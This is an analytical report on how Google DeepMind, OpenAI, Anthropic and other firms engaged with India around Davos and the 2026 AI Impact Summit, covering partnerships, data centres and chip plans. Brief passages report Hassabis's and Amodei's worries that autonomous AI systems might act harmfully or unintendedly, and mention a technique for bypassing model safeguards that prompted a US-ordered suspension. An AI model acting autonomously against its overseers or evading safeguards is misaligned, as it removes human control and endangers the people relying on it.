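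Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Indian public bodies about four weeks after the meeting. The timing suggests that the meeting might also have helped bring it about, but the other evidence points against this. Four weeks would be very little time to arrange a partnership among several organisations from scratch. The two main public bodies also sit outside Vaishnaw's ministry. The Department of Science and Technology oversees the research foundation involved, and the schools programme belongs to NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. When Vaishnaw summed up his Davos meetings for Moneycontrol on 22 January, he spoke of general optimism about India and of companies wanting a bigger presence there, but announced nothing with DeepMind, according to Storyboard18 (2026).

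### Advice that suited Google

Hassabis told Moneycontrol that India should concentrate on applied AI and work closely with the companies that already supply foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. He said the world had enough suppliers of those models. Vaishnaw shared his preference for applications but also wanted India to have sovereign models.

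The advice suited Google, which is one of the existing suppliers, but Storyboard18 set it beside similar advice from Nandan Nilekani, the Indian chairman of the IT company Infosys, who did not have the same interest in selling Google's models. Nilekani wanted India to become the world capital of AI uses and stay out of the race to build large language models. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam AI, warned that a country without sovereign models risked becoming a "digital colony". He had a commercial interest too, because the government had chosen his firm to help build them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, had argued a year earlier that governments should fund such models because they would bring a strategic advantage.

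Nilekani and Hassabis have the stronger case on near-term returns, because a useful program can help a farmer or a hospital no matter who trained the model behind it. Raghavan worries that the supplier could raise its prices or withdraw the model, and a good application does not remove that risk. India could reasonably follow Hassabis's advice for most of its spending and still pay for some models of its own.

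### What Hassabis said in India

Hassabis started his visit in Bengaluru, where he appeared on 17 February at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), a leading research university, with its director, Govindan Rangarajan. IISc's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026), contains his fullest remarks on what AI still lacked. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, and said the systems of the time fell short in creativity, long-term planning and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. He said they were also inconsistent, because they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then fail at a fairly simple problem because of its wording.

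Hassabis proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He thought a system that could pass this test was still a few years away.

The moderator, Varun Mayya, asked about India's IT services, which he said bring in more than $200 billion of exports. Many of the engineers behind them, he said, now compete with models that are getting better at writing software. Hassabis advised engineers to become extremely good with AI tools, which he thought could make one person about ten times as productive. He added that the tools put engineers everywhere on a more equal footing because nearly everyone has access to the same ones. That is encouraging for someone starting a company in Bengaluru but less so for an outsourcing firm, whose foreign clients have the same tools and may decide to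 do the work themselves. Vaishnaw's hope of making India the world's biggest supplier of AI services depends on those clients continuing to buy.

The next day Hassabis gave a keynote at the summit's research symposium in Bharat Mandapam, moderated by the Indian AI researcher Balaraman Ravindran, according to AI Spectrum India. He said the summit came at a critical time because more autonomous, "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, were beginning to appear, Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. He also returned to continual learning, and complained that developers train a system and then release it more or less frozen.

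His estimates of when AGI would arrive varied slightly during the week. At the symposium he put it five to eight years away, according to Outlook Business' *AI is a Huge Opportunity for India's Youth* (2026). In a 15-minute keynote on the main stage on 19 February, he said it was on the horizon, "maybe within the next five years". The second estimate sounds more urgent, and the two overlap only at five years. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) includes the full text of the keynote, but its summary changes his "maybe" to "likely".

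Hassabis told the main audience that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast, over a decade instead of a century. Because nobody yet knew how the technology would develop, he wanted researchers to study what the systems could do and to build guardrails and monitoring. He also wanted governments, social scientists, artists and philosophers involved. He said India would "be a powerhouse for AI across the globe" and praised the students he had met at IISc.

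Half an hour after that speech began, he was due at a roundtable with Prime Minister Narendra Modi and about 28 chief executives. Vaishnaw chaired it and asked everyone to be brief. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) shows that Hassabis spoke third, after Google's Sundar Pichai and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He talked mostly about science and repeated his comparison with the Industrial Revolution, this time multiplying its two factors of ten to get "100 times the impact". By his figures, the total impact would be ten times as large and the impact per year 100 times as large. He said little about risk beyond "if we get this right".

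The conversation Hassabis had looked forward to in January continued, at least in a crowded room where Vaishnaw called on the speakers. Pichai, who outranks Hassabis, held Google's separate talks with India's leaders. PMIndia's *Google CEO meets PM* reports that he and Modi discussed how Google could work with Indian students and professionals. Lokmat Times' *Ashwini Vaishnaw meets Sundar Pichai at India AI Summit* (2026) reports that his talks with Vaishnaw covered investment in data centres.

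Hassabis was blunter about the dangers when speaking to the BBC in New Delhi. He said research on the threats from AI "needs to be done urgently" and the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks", according to the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished. According to Mugglehead, he had two risks in mind: people might use beneficial AI for harmful purposes, and increasingly autonomous systems might do things nobody intended. He had also said in one of his summit speeches that reducing some of the risks would require international cooperation, according to a transcript on CEO Interviews.

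The American government rejected that kind of approach at the same summit. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". Hassabis told Outlook Business that India's approach to AI policy was "very sensible", but he did not say whether its voluntary guidelines amounted to the smart regulation he wanted.

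Stanford GSB (2026) reported that in June, after the summit, Hassabis warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI laboratories and again asked for smart regulation, this time "fleet-footed" enough to keep up.

### The agreements of 18 February

Google DeepMind published its plans for India during the summit, in *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026). The post presented them as part of the company's National Partnerships for AI programme, under which it was already working with the American and British governments. The post combined new agreements with a worldwide grant programme and some work that had already begun. Axios (2026) listed the partnership among the summit's main deals, alongside announcements from OpenAI and Nvidia.

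| Partner or programme | What Google promised or described | Published sum |
|---|---|---|
| Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), a public research funder | access to AI models for science, hackathons, training and mentoring | none |
| Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Science | competitive grants for scientists, charities and social businesses that use AI in research | $30 million, worldwide |
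| Atal Tinkering Labs, government-backed school workshops | an AI assistant for students, help for teachers, and lessons in robotics and coding | none |
| PM Publishers, a private textbook company | Gemini study aids for two million textbooks in 2,000 schools | none |
| Indian Institute of Technology Bombay | a research hub for Indian language technology | $2 million, from an earlier contribution |

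The $30 million challenge, the largest sum, is open to applicants in India "and around the world", according to Hassabis and his co-authors. Indian projects therefore have to compete for the money and could receive any share of it. Ammad (2026), in *Google DeepMind partners with ANRF to expand AI research, education access*, reported that the initiative with ANRF "includes" the challenge, which could be misread to mean that the money is reserved for India. The $2 million for the language hub is the only sum in the announcement specifically for an Indian institution, and Google.org, the company's charitable arm, had contributed it before the summit.

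Google offered ANRF tools and training. The tools include AlphaGenome, which helps scientists work out how DNA mutations affect genes, and AI Co-scientist, a group of AI agents that acts as a research collaborator. Such tools were already in demand in India, which had more than 180,000 AlphaFold users, the fourth-largest number of any country. Free access is valuable to a laboratory that could not build such models itself, but it does not pay for equipment or salaries. At IISc, Rangarajan had put India's research funding at 0.7 per cent of GDP and said it should rise to at least 2 per cent. The announcement gave no duration for the ANRF partnership and no target for the number of researchers it would reach, so it will be hard to judge whether it has worked.

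The schools project has the clearest follow-up. In February Google stressed the scale of the Atal network, which serves more than 10,000 schools and 11 million students. Later in the year it launched ATL Saathi, a Gemini-based web application that helps teachers deliver the network's curriculum and choose experiments. According to Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026), the application was going to 100 schools in 2026, and Google aimed to reach 10,000 eventually. On the February figures, 100 schools would have roughly 110,000 students, or about 1 per cent of the network. A small start is sensible for software that teachers will rely on, but Google had also promised an assistant for students, and ATL Saathi is only for teachers.

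The company's evidence that such tools help students learn was thin at the time. Hassabis and his co-authors cited a randomised study of Gemini in mathematics classes at a school in Lucknow. Its early analysis found that students were trying to develop their understanding, rather than just get an answer, in almost three out of four conversations. That is a good sign about how students used the tool, but it does not measure how much mathematics they learned.

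IISc has also started using DeepMind's AI Research Foundations curriculum, a free 56-hour course that teaches students to build and adapt language models. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, will offer it too. The course fits Vaishnaw's plans better than Hassabis's advice in Davos did, because it teaches some of the skills India needs for sovereign models.

Indian public bodies have meanwhile been building applications on a foreign company's models, as Hassabis recommended. Google says the National Health Authority used Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, to build Aarogya Setu 2.0, a new public health record app. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences is using MedGemma, a medical version, to develop tools for leprosy and for sexual and reproductive health. Open models partly address Raghavan's worry about dependence. An organisation can download a copy and run it on its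 own machines, where Google could not simply switch it off, but India would still rely on Google for the next version.

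## OpenAI and Anthropic: an envoy at Davos and a guest already confirmed

Unlike Google, which offers open models, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they control, so their Indian customers depend on them day to day. The two companies are close rivals. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive.

India dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic at different levels. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met Prime Minister Modi three months before Davos and was already on the December guest list for the summit. At Davos, Vaishnaw met Chris Lehane of OpenAI. The ministry had not yet announced that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would come to New Delhi.

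### Lehane's meeting and Altman's plans

Lehane is a political strategist who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later ran policy at Airbnb. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and, as chief global affairs officer, handles its relations with governments. He was a natural choice for Vaishnaw to meet about regulation or data centres, and he could take a request back to Altman.

Vaishnaw described the meeting only in the post that also covered Hassabis, and said nothing specific to OpenAI. The ANI story that Asianet Newsable published quoted a reply from Hassabis but none from Lehane, and did not mention Altman. It is therefore unclear whether Vaishnaw used the meeting to ask that Altman attend in person.

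On 27 January, after the meeting, Storyboard18's *Sam Altman plans India visit in mid-February as global AI leaders gather* (2026) relayed a television report that Altman was planning a trip to India but was not a confirmed speaker at the summit. Unnamed sources expected him to be in New Delhi the week of the summit for closed-door meetings. Firstpost cited a similar report by TechCrunch, which said OpenAI was organising those meetings separately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India’s AI Summit to Draw World’s Top Tech Leaders This February* reported that OpenAI was also planning an invitation-only event for venture capital firms and senior executives on 19 February, the summit's main day.

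In late January, Altman had a trip planned for summit week but no announced role in the summit. Press lists of guests included him in early February, though an NDTV report on his planned session with students at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi noted that the public agenda still did not list him as a speaker. By mid-February, ETV Bharat listed him among the confirmed guests. On 19 February he gave a keynote and joined Modi's roundtable.

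No direct evidence links the Davos meeting to Altman's public appearance, and neither Vaishnaw nor OpenAI publicly credited the meeting. It could have helped turn a week of private meetings into a public appearance, since that change came in the weeks after Lehane and Vaishnaw met. But Altman had other good reasons to accept a speaking slot, since he was going to be in the city anyway and OpenAI had a large agreement with an Indian company to announce. The organisers may also just have been slow to update their agenda.

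### Amodei's visit in October

Amodei met Modi in New Delhi on 11 October 2025. According to PMIndia (2025), they discussed Anthropic's expansion in India and the fivefold rise since June in the use there of Claude Code, its programming tool. Modi welcomed the expansion and hoped it would help in education, health care and agriculture. Amodei praised India's approach to AI policy.

He was in India to meet officials and companies, including the conglomerate Reliance, and Anthropic had just said it would open an office there in early 2026, according to Outlook Business' *After OpenAI and Google, Anthropic Plans India Foray with B’luru Office*. Eleven weeks later, Krishnan named him as a confirmed guest. The official account of the October meeting does not mention the summit, so it is unclear whether Modi invited him then. Either way, the New Delhi summit was a convenient place for Anthropic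 to promote its planned office.

Amodei was also at Davos. In Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), he compared AI chips to nuclear weapons. There is no public record of him meeting Vaishnaw there. They may have spoken privately, but Vaishnaw didn't need to persuade him to attend the summit, because the ministry had announced him as a guest three weeks earlier.

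### What the companies wanted from India

Both companies wanted to turn heavy use in India into business. Eastern Mirror reported that Altman wrote in an article before the summit that India had OpenAI's second-largest user base, after the United States. He also called India a potential "full-stack AI leader", which was consistent with Vaishnaw's claim that the country was working on all five layers.

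| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| India's rank | second-largest user base | second-largest market for Claude.ai |
| Size or growth | more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users | annualised revenue in India doubled between October and February |
| Main users or uses | more than a third of users are students | nearly half of use is computing and mathematics; 12 per cent is education |
| Offices in February 2026 | New Delhi, with Mumbai and Bengaluru planned | Bengaluru |

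The figures come from the companies and are hard to compare. OpenAI (2026) counted people, while Anthropic reported growth in revenue but not the revenue itself, so the doubling could be from a small base. Even in second place, India had only 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's customers in 2025, according to *Explained*, an article by Lakshmi T (2026) in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer.

OpenAI had a huge number of users, but many were students, who are less likely than companies to pay much. It was hiring Indian staff in enterprise sales and technical deployment, as well as lawyers and policy specialists to deal with AI regulation. Anthropic had fewer consumers and more programmers among its users. In January it appointed Irina Ghose as head of its Indian business. According to Anthropic, she had previously been managing director of Microsoft India, where she led sales of AI to banks, manufacturers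 and government.

Anthropic's customers already included Air India, which was using Claude Code to write software, and the financial technology company CRED, which reported delivering new features twice as fast. The IT services company Cognizant was giving Claude to 350,000 employees worldwide.

Data rules affected both companies' chances of selling to banks and public bodies. India's data protection law allows companies to send personal data abroad, but the government can restrict transfers to countries it names. The central bank is stricter and requires companies to store payment data only in India. Some records banks use to verify customers' identities also have to stay in the country. Under these rules, a bank could test a chatbot on harmless text but would struggle to use it for real transactions if the model ran abroad.

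Processing data in India was therefore commercially important. The government also made it cheaper by giving foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from services they deliver through Indian data centres. The tax holiday mostly benefits companies that own cloud services, such as Amazon, but they could pass some of the saving on to AI laboratories that rent from them.

### What India wanted in return

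India wanted more from OpenAI and Anthropic than two famous speakers. Modi had asked for help with public services, and Vaishnaw's plans required data centres and millions of trained workers. India also needed models that worked well in its own languages, since a farmer who speaks only Marathi gets little from a model that is reliable only in English.

Before the summit, Anthropic gathered better training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, and said its models had improved as a result. In February it announced a project with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project to test models on local tasks in farming and law. It planned to publish the tests, which would let Indian buyers compare Claude with its competitors, including Indian models.

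Neither company offered India a sovereign model. OpenAI used the phrase "sovereign AI infrastructure" for data centres in India that would run OpenAI's models. These centres could keep Indian data in the country, but OpenAI would still decide which models ran there and on what terms.

### Superintelligence, jobs and control

Altman and Amodei both told the summit on 19 February that AI could surpass people at most intellectual work within a few years. Amodei repeated his phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means a large group of AI agents that are better than most humans at most things and can work together at superhuman speed. In Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them, but added that "of course we could be wrong".

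His main worry was concentration of power. He said that if one company or country controlled the technology, it could lead to ruin, so the only fair and safe course was to "democratise" AI. He accepted that sharing control would let some things go wrong, but thought this was better than risking one enormous, permanent failure, such as a totalitarian government that nobody could remove.

Wider access to AI makes it harder for one government or company to dominate, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. Altman, for example, expected very capable open-source biology models that could help people create new pathogens. He proposed that society as a whole build up its defences, in addition to safety work on the models. He also wanted developers to release systems in stages, so that people had time to adapt, and said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy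 Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, to coordinate between countries.

At Modi's roundtable that afternoon, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI also warned about concentration, according to Digital Watch. He proposed open-source models that anyone can modify and run without outside control. Altman said there that countries needed "their own sovereign approaches", but OpenAI's offer to India was largely access to its own products. That would democratise the benefits of AI much more than control over it.

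Amodei said he worried that AI models might act autonomously in harmful ways, that individuals and governments might misuse them, and that people might lose their jobs. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that he wanted to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, as government AI security institutes do elsewhere. In a separate conversation at the summit, he said systems had to be predictable and stay under human control, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026).

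His most specific offer concerned jobs. Anthropic publishes statistics on how people use its models, and he promised to share more of this data with the Indian government and bring economists, labour leaders and officials together to discuss it. He encouraged other companies to publish similar data. Anthropic's data could give officials early warning of changes in the software industry, where Indians use Claude most. Officials would learn much less from it about farm workers or shopkeepers, who are far less likely to use Claude.

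Altman talked more about the effects on workers but proposed less to help them. He warned that "it'll be very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways", but predicted that people would find new and better things to do, as they had after earlier technological changes. Neither man estimated how many Indian jobs were at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just announced agreements with large Indian IT services firms, whose programmers do some of the work that the two companies' coding tools can increasingly do.

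The rivalry between Altman and Amodei got more attention than their differences on policy. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) noted that they did not hold hands on stage with Modi. At the roundtable, Vaishnaw told Amodei that his picture with Altman had already gone viral.

### OpenAI's agreement with Tata

OpenAI announced its plans on 18 February under the name "OpenAI for India". The main partner was Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), starting with 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity and possibly growing to 1 gigawatt (GW).

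Even the first stage would be large by Indian standards. If each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100 MW could power roughly 50,000. Vaishnaw's shared national pool had 38,000 GPUs at the time of Davos, many of them older and less powerful than the chips OpenAI would probably use. OpenAI did not publish the value of the agreement or a date for the first 100 MW.

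Tata also planned to give its employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. OpenAI said this would take several years and start with "hundreds of thousands" of TCS staff. Knowles (2026), in *Tata & OpenAI forge major AI partnership for India*, put the number at "several thousand" Tata employees. The smaller number may describe a first batch, or one of the figures may be wrong. As a party to the agreement, OpenAI is the better source on the plan, but it also had a reason to publicise the larger number.

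OpenAI promised more than 100,000 student licences for the education version of ChatGPT, through institutions such as the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. That is few compared with the more than 33 million Indian students who, according to Altman, were already using ChatGPT every week.

In September, HyperVault secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for the data centre project, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). The article reported that the campus would have a capacity of up to 1 GW and that HyperVault and its partners expected to spend up to 70,000 crore (700 billion) rupees on it. *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026) converted this to about $8.2 billion and gave a target opening date of 2 June 2028. Before September, TCS and the investment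 firm TPG had together committed up to 18,000 crore rupees to HyperVault, about a quarter of the campus's maximum cost.

By late 2026 Tata had land and some of the money, but the campus was still well over a year from opening. HyperVault planned to build it in phases as customers asked for capacity, so the full gigawatt was a maximum. The announcement described the intended customers as frontier AI companies and large cloud providers, without naming OpenAI. Given the campus's size and the earlier agreement, OpenAI may well get its capacity there, but neither company had publicly linked OpenAI to the campus.

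The campus is connected to Davos, though not to Vaishnaw. According to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026), the idea followed a January meeting there between Natarajan Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata's holding company, and Revanth Reddy, chief minister of Telangana, whose capital is Hyderabad. Telangana then competed with five other states for the project. A state leader can offer land and speed up local permits, which may make him more useful to a data centre builder than a national minister.

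### Anthropic's partners and its local service

Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office on 16 February, its second in Asia after Tokyo, and announced a longer list of smaller projects. The biggest commercial partner was the IT company Infosys, which planned to combine Claude with its own software to build AI agents for telecommunications, banking and manufacturing. Anthropic did not publish that agreement's value either. Amodei said Infosys had the industry knowledge to turn a good demonstration into something that works in a regulated business.

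The social projects had more measurable targets. Pratham, an education charity, was testing a Claude-based exam practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools and planned to reach 100 schools by the end of 2026. Adalat AI, which works on access to justice, started a national WhatsApp helpline that uses Claude to update people on their court cases and translate legal documents. India has about 50 million pending cases, and litigants often wait months for routine news, so even a simple service could save many people a trip to court.

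*Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reported on 4 August that Anthropic would offer local access to Claude because Indian organisations were asking for it. Customers can now use Amazon's Bedrock service to have their prompts and Claude's answers processed on servers in India. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* listed Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the supported models. Because Anthropic rents this capacity from Amazon and has no data centres of its own in India, it could offer the service within six months of the summit, while OpenAI's partner was still looking for land.

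Local processing helps a bank comply with data rules, but the bank can still lose access to the model. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Lakshmi T reported that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a technique for bypassing the models' safeguards to find flaws in software.

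This was close to the situation Vaishnaw had described at Davos, in which another country switches off a powerful model. Some customers found substitutes quickly, as he had predicted. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But an Indian company that switched to these models would still have depended on a foreign supplier. The shutdown is better evidence for having several suppliers than for the strength of India's own models.

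Cybersecurity gave India another reason to stay close to Anthropic. In June, India was one of 15 countries that joined Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme in which organisations use Mythos Preview, a restricted model, to look for weaknesses in their systems. By August, a handful of Indian government agencies and companies had access to the model. This access is directly relevant to the central bank's concern about Mythos-class models.

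Anthropic's work with the government grew later in the year. On 3 December it announced an applied AI laboratory in India, which it expects to open in early 2027 with a small team of local engineers, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). Tino Cuéllar, who has the same job title at Anthropic as Lehane at OpenAI, met Krishnan at the IT ministry during his visit. Anthropic was already helping one government body modernise online public services and helping India's computer emergency response team use AI against cyberattacks.

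Pratham and Adalat AI were still using Claude in December, though the agency report did not give the number of schools Pratham had reached. Anthropic had certified nearly 5,000 people across its partner network in August, and said it supported Modi's aim of training 10 million citizens in AI skills. The joint safety testing that Amodei had proposed in February was not among the projects listed.

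## Google Cloud, IBM and Meta: investment, chips and deepfakes

Vaishnaw also met Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Joel Kaplan of Meta that week. The published accounts of these meetings concern a data centre, advanced chips and deepfakes. They don't connect the meetings with the AI Impact Summit, which Vaishnaw did mention in his post about Hassabis and Lehane.

The government's summary of his week, published by AI Spectrum India (2026), opens with the summit's three objectives and mentions Kurian and Kaplan only in its last paragraph. Vaishnaw may well have raised the summit in person, since it was only four weeks away, but he had plenty of other business in Davos. On 22 January he reported talks with the shipping company Maersk about ports, railways and semiconductor materials, according to The Morung Express' *India’s growth story wins global trust at Davos*.

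### Thomas Kurian and the Visakhapatnam AI hub

Kurian runs Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations. The government's summary mentions his meeting with Vaishnaw alongside two examples of Google's commitment to India: a "$15 billion AI data centre in Vizag" and partnerships with Indian start-ups. Google Cloud had announced the Vizag (Visakhapatnam) hub three months earlier, in October 2025, in Google's *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment*. It planned to spend about $15 billion between 2026 and 2030, its largest investment in India up to then.

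The money covers a data centre, new energy sources, a larger fibre-optic network and a landing point for several international subsea cables. The landing point would give India another route for internet traffic besides Mumbai and Chennai. Google's partners are AdaniConneX, a data centre company part-owned by the Adani Group, and the telecoms operator Airtel.

Google described the campus as "capable of gigawatt-scale compute capacity", which leaves open how much of that capacity it will install by 2030. A gigawatt, ten times the first stage of OpenAI's agreement with Tata, could power roughly 500,000 GPUs. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would use up the whole $15 billion. Google designs its own AI chips, which probably cost it less, but filling the campus may still take more money or time than the announcement covers. Outsiders will also find it hard to track the installed capacity because,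 according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026), Google does not disclose the power capacity of individual sites.

In his New Delhi keynote on 19 February, Sundar Pichai recalled passing through Visakhapatnam by train as a student, when it was "a quiet and modest coastal city", and described the hub planned there. Lokmat Times reported that his talks with Vaishnaw covered data centres, cooperation on AI standards, and AI research in education, health care and renewable energy. Vaishnaw's meeting with Kurian was therefore one of several contacts about a project that Google had already committed to, and there is no sign that it changed the plan.

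### From the groundbreaking to the 2028 opening

Vaishnaw and N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, laid the foundation stone on 28 April. At the ceremony, Vaishnaw asked Google and other technology companies to make servers, GPU systems and memory chips in India, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, CM Chandrababu Naidu lay foundation for Google Cloud* (2026). He also called for joint research into reducing the power and water that such projects use.

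Google has met part of that request. On 8 May, after meeting its executives, Vaishnaw posted that the company was exploring making servers and drones in India, according to Outlook Business' *Google Bets Big on India for AI, Servers and Drone Manufacturing* (2026). On 1 December Google and the state government announced a plant in Visakhapatnam that will assemble complete AI computing systems, rack by rack, near where Google will use them. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) described this as "light manufacturing". The plant will combine AI chips with cooling and networking equipment, but the most advanced chips will presumably still come from abroad, because no Indian factory can make them yet.

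The state has allocated about 600 acres across three sites, where excavators were still clearing forest and farmland in October. On 12 November, Naidu said the data centre would be completed and inaugurated on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day, according to *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026). But *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), which draws on an interview with Google's regional infrastructure head, Alexander Smith, gives 2028 as the opening date for the first phase only. Since spending is planned until 2030, Naidu's ceremony will probably open just that phase.

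Smith expects the hub to serve Google's own products, such as Search and YouTube, as well as cloud customers. He said an eye hospital already uses AI to detect diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and that local computing power could help spread the screening to hundreds of hospitals. He also mentioned Sarvam AI, which builds Indian-language tools on Google's Gemma models. The hub mainly strengthens the infrastructure layer of Vaishnaw's five, but a foreign company will decide how to use much of it.

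### Land, water and power

The hub has met local opposition. Chandala Sadamma, a farmer, received more than $82,000 for two acres where she had grown mangoes and cashews, and told the news agency AFP that seeing the cleared land made her "feel like crying" (The New Indian Express, *Google faces backlash against India data centre*, 2026). At the price she received, all 600 acres would cost about $25 million, less than 0.2 per cent of Google's planned investment. The state government said it was also building new housing for people who had lived on the site.

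Activists want a moratorium on new data centres across Andhra Pradesh until independent studies of their environmental and social effects are public. Smith said that Google commissions independent assessments of power, water, ecology and noise 12 to 24 months before a project begins. That only partly meets the activists' demands, because they also want the results made public and studies of all the data centres planned for the state. Reliance, for example, plans a 1.5-gigawatt cluster in the same city, 50% larger than Google's. There could be enough power and water for one campus but not for all of them together.

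Google chose air cooling for the hub because its own assessment found pressure on the local water supply. Air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporating water, so it moves some of the strain to the grid. Google says it will pay for the power lines the hub needs and invest in clean energy beyond what regulations require. In December it added three years of funding for projects including battery storage with the local electricity company. Its promise to replenish 120 per cent of the fresh water it consumes is a weaker concession to local conditions than the air cooling, because it covers the company's operations as a whole and not this site.

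### Arvind Krishna and the path to 3 nanometres

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, and Vaishnaw both graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. *Ashwini Vaishnaw meets IBM and Meta Chiefs at Davos*, an ANI story of 21 January carried by The Tribune, reported that working with IBM would strengthen India's efforts in advanced chips, "including 7 nm and 2 nm", and help train specialists. The government's summary of the week gives 3 nm as the final step instead of 2 nm, describing "a clearly mapped path", with partners including IBM, from 28 nm to 7 nm by 2030 and 3 nm by 2032.

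A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. Chipmakers once named each generation of manufacturing technology, called a node, after the size of part of a transistor, one of the tiny switches that make up a chip. The names are now only labels, and the gates of neighbouring transistors on a 3 nm chip are nearly 50 nm apart. A lower number still means more transistors fit into the same area, which generally makes a chip faster or more efficient.

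Process names such as "28 nm" and "7 nm" exaggerate how many more transistors fit on newer chips. If the names were true lengths, going from 28 nm to 7 nm would fit (28 ÷ 7)² = 16 times as many transistors into each square millimetre. The real increase was about threefold on the processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry.

| Node | Transistors per square millimetre at TSMC | Start of volume production at TSMC | India |
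|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about 30 million | 2011 | first large plant due to open in 2028, with older nodes first |
| 7 nm | about 90 million | 2018 | 2030, according to Vaishnaw |
| 3 nm | about 200 million | 2022 | 2032, according to Vaishnaw |

The difference between these nodes matters a lot for AI. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 GPU that developers used to train many large models, is a 7 nm chip. If India kept to the timetable, it would reach 7 nm manufacturing ten years after the A100 came out. The difference matters less for cars, railways and telecoms equipment, which mostly use older chips. Vaishnaw said at Davos that nearly 75 per cent of the world's chips by volume were between 28 and 90 nm, and that India would master those first.

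Starting with simple chips is sensible, but counting chips by number overstates their share of the market's value. TSMC earns most of its revenue from chips at 5 nm and below. A country could supply a large share of the world's simple chips and still import nearly all the expensive ones in its data centres.

IBM can help with part of the later plan. Its researchers made a 2 nm test chip in 2021, which may explain why ANI mentioned 2 nm. But IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015, so it can contribute research and training, while someone else has to build and run a plant. New India Abroad reported that Krishna also called for AI sovereignty in India and a focus on real-world applications while he was in Davos. Both ideas were close to Vaishnaw's own.

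### How far Indian chip production has come

India's chip plants have started work faster than Vaishnaw forecast. In January he expected four to begin commercial production during 2026. Three were running by early July, according to Prokerala's *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end* (2026), and five by late September, according to Hindustan Times' *Beyond the fabs* (2026). Business Today's *From chips to fabs* (2026) reported that the government had approved 12 projects worth a total of $20 billion.

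These openings are weak evidence of progress towards 7 nm, though, because making a chip involves two very different stages. A fabrication plant, or fab, first builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Another plant then cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them. Firoz (2026) explains in *India's chip push* that the American company Micron's plant in Gujarat does the second kind of work. The CG Semi plant that opened in the same state in the summer does too. This work brings jobs and experience, but a country can do it well for years without learning to build circuits on a wafer.

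Tata Electronics is still building India's first commercial fab with the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC at Dholera, also in Gujarat. The plant will cost about $10.7 billion. Tata's holding company presented 28 nm as the group's starting point in its annual report for the year to March 2025. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that the plant would start mainly with 90 nm, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026). Tata replied that it had always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later. PSMC said it was normal to start with more mature technology.

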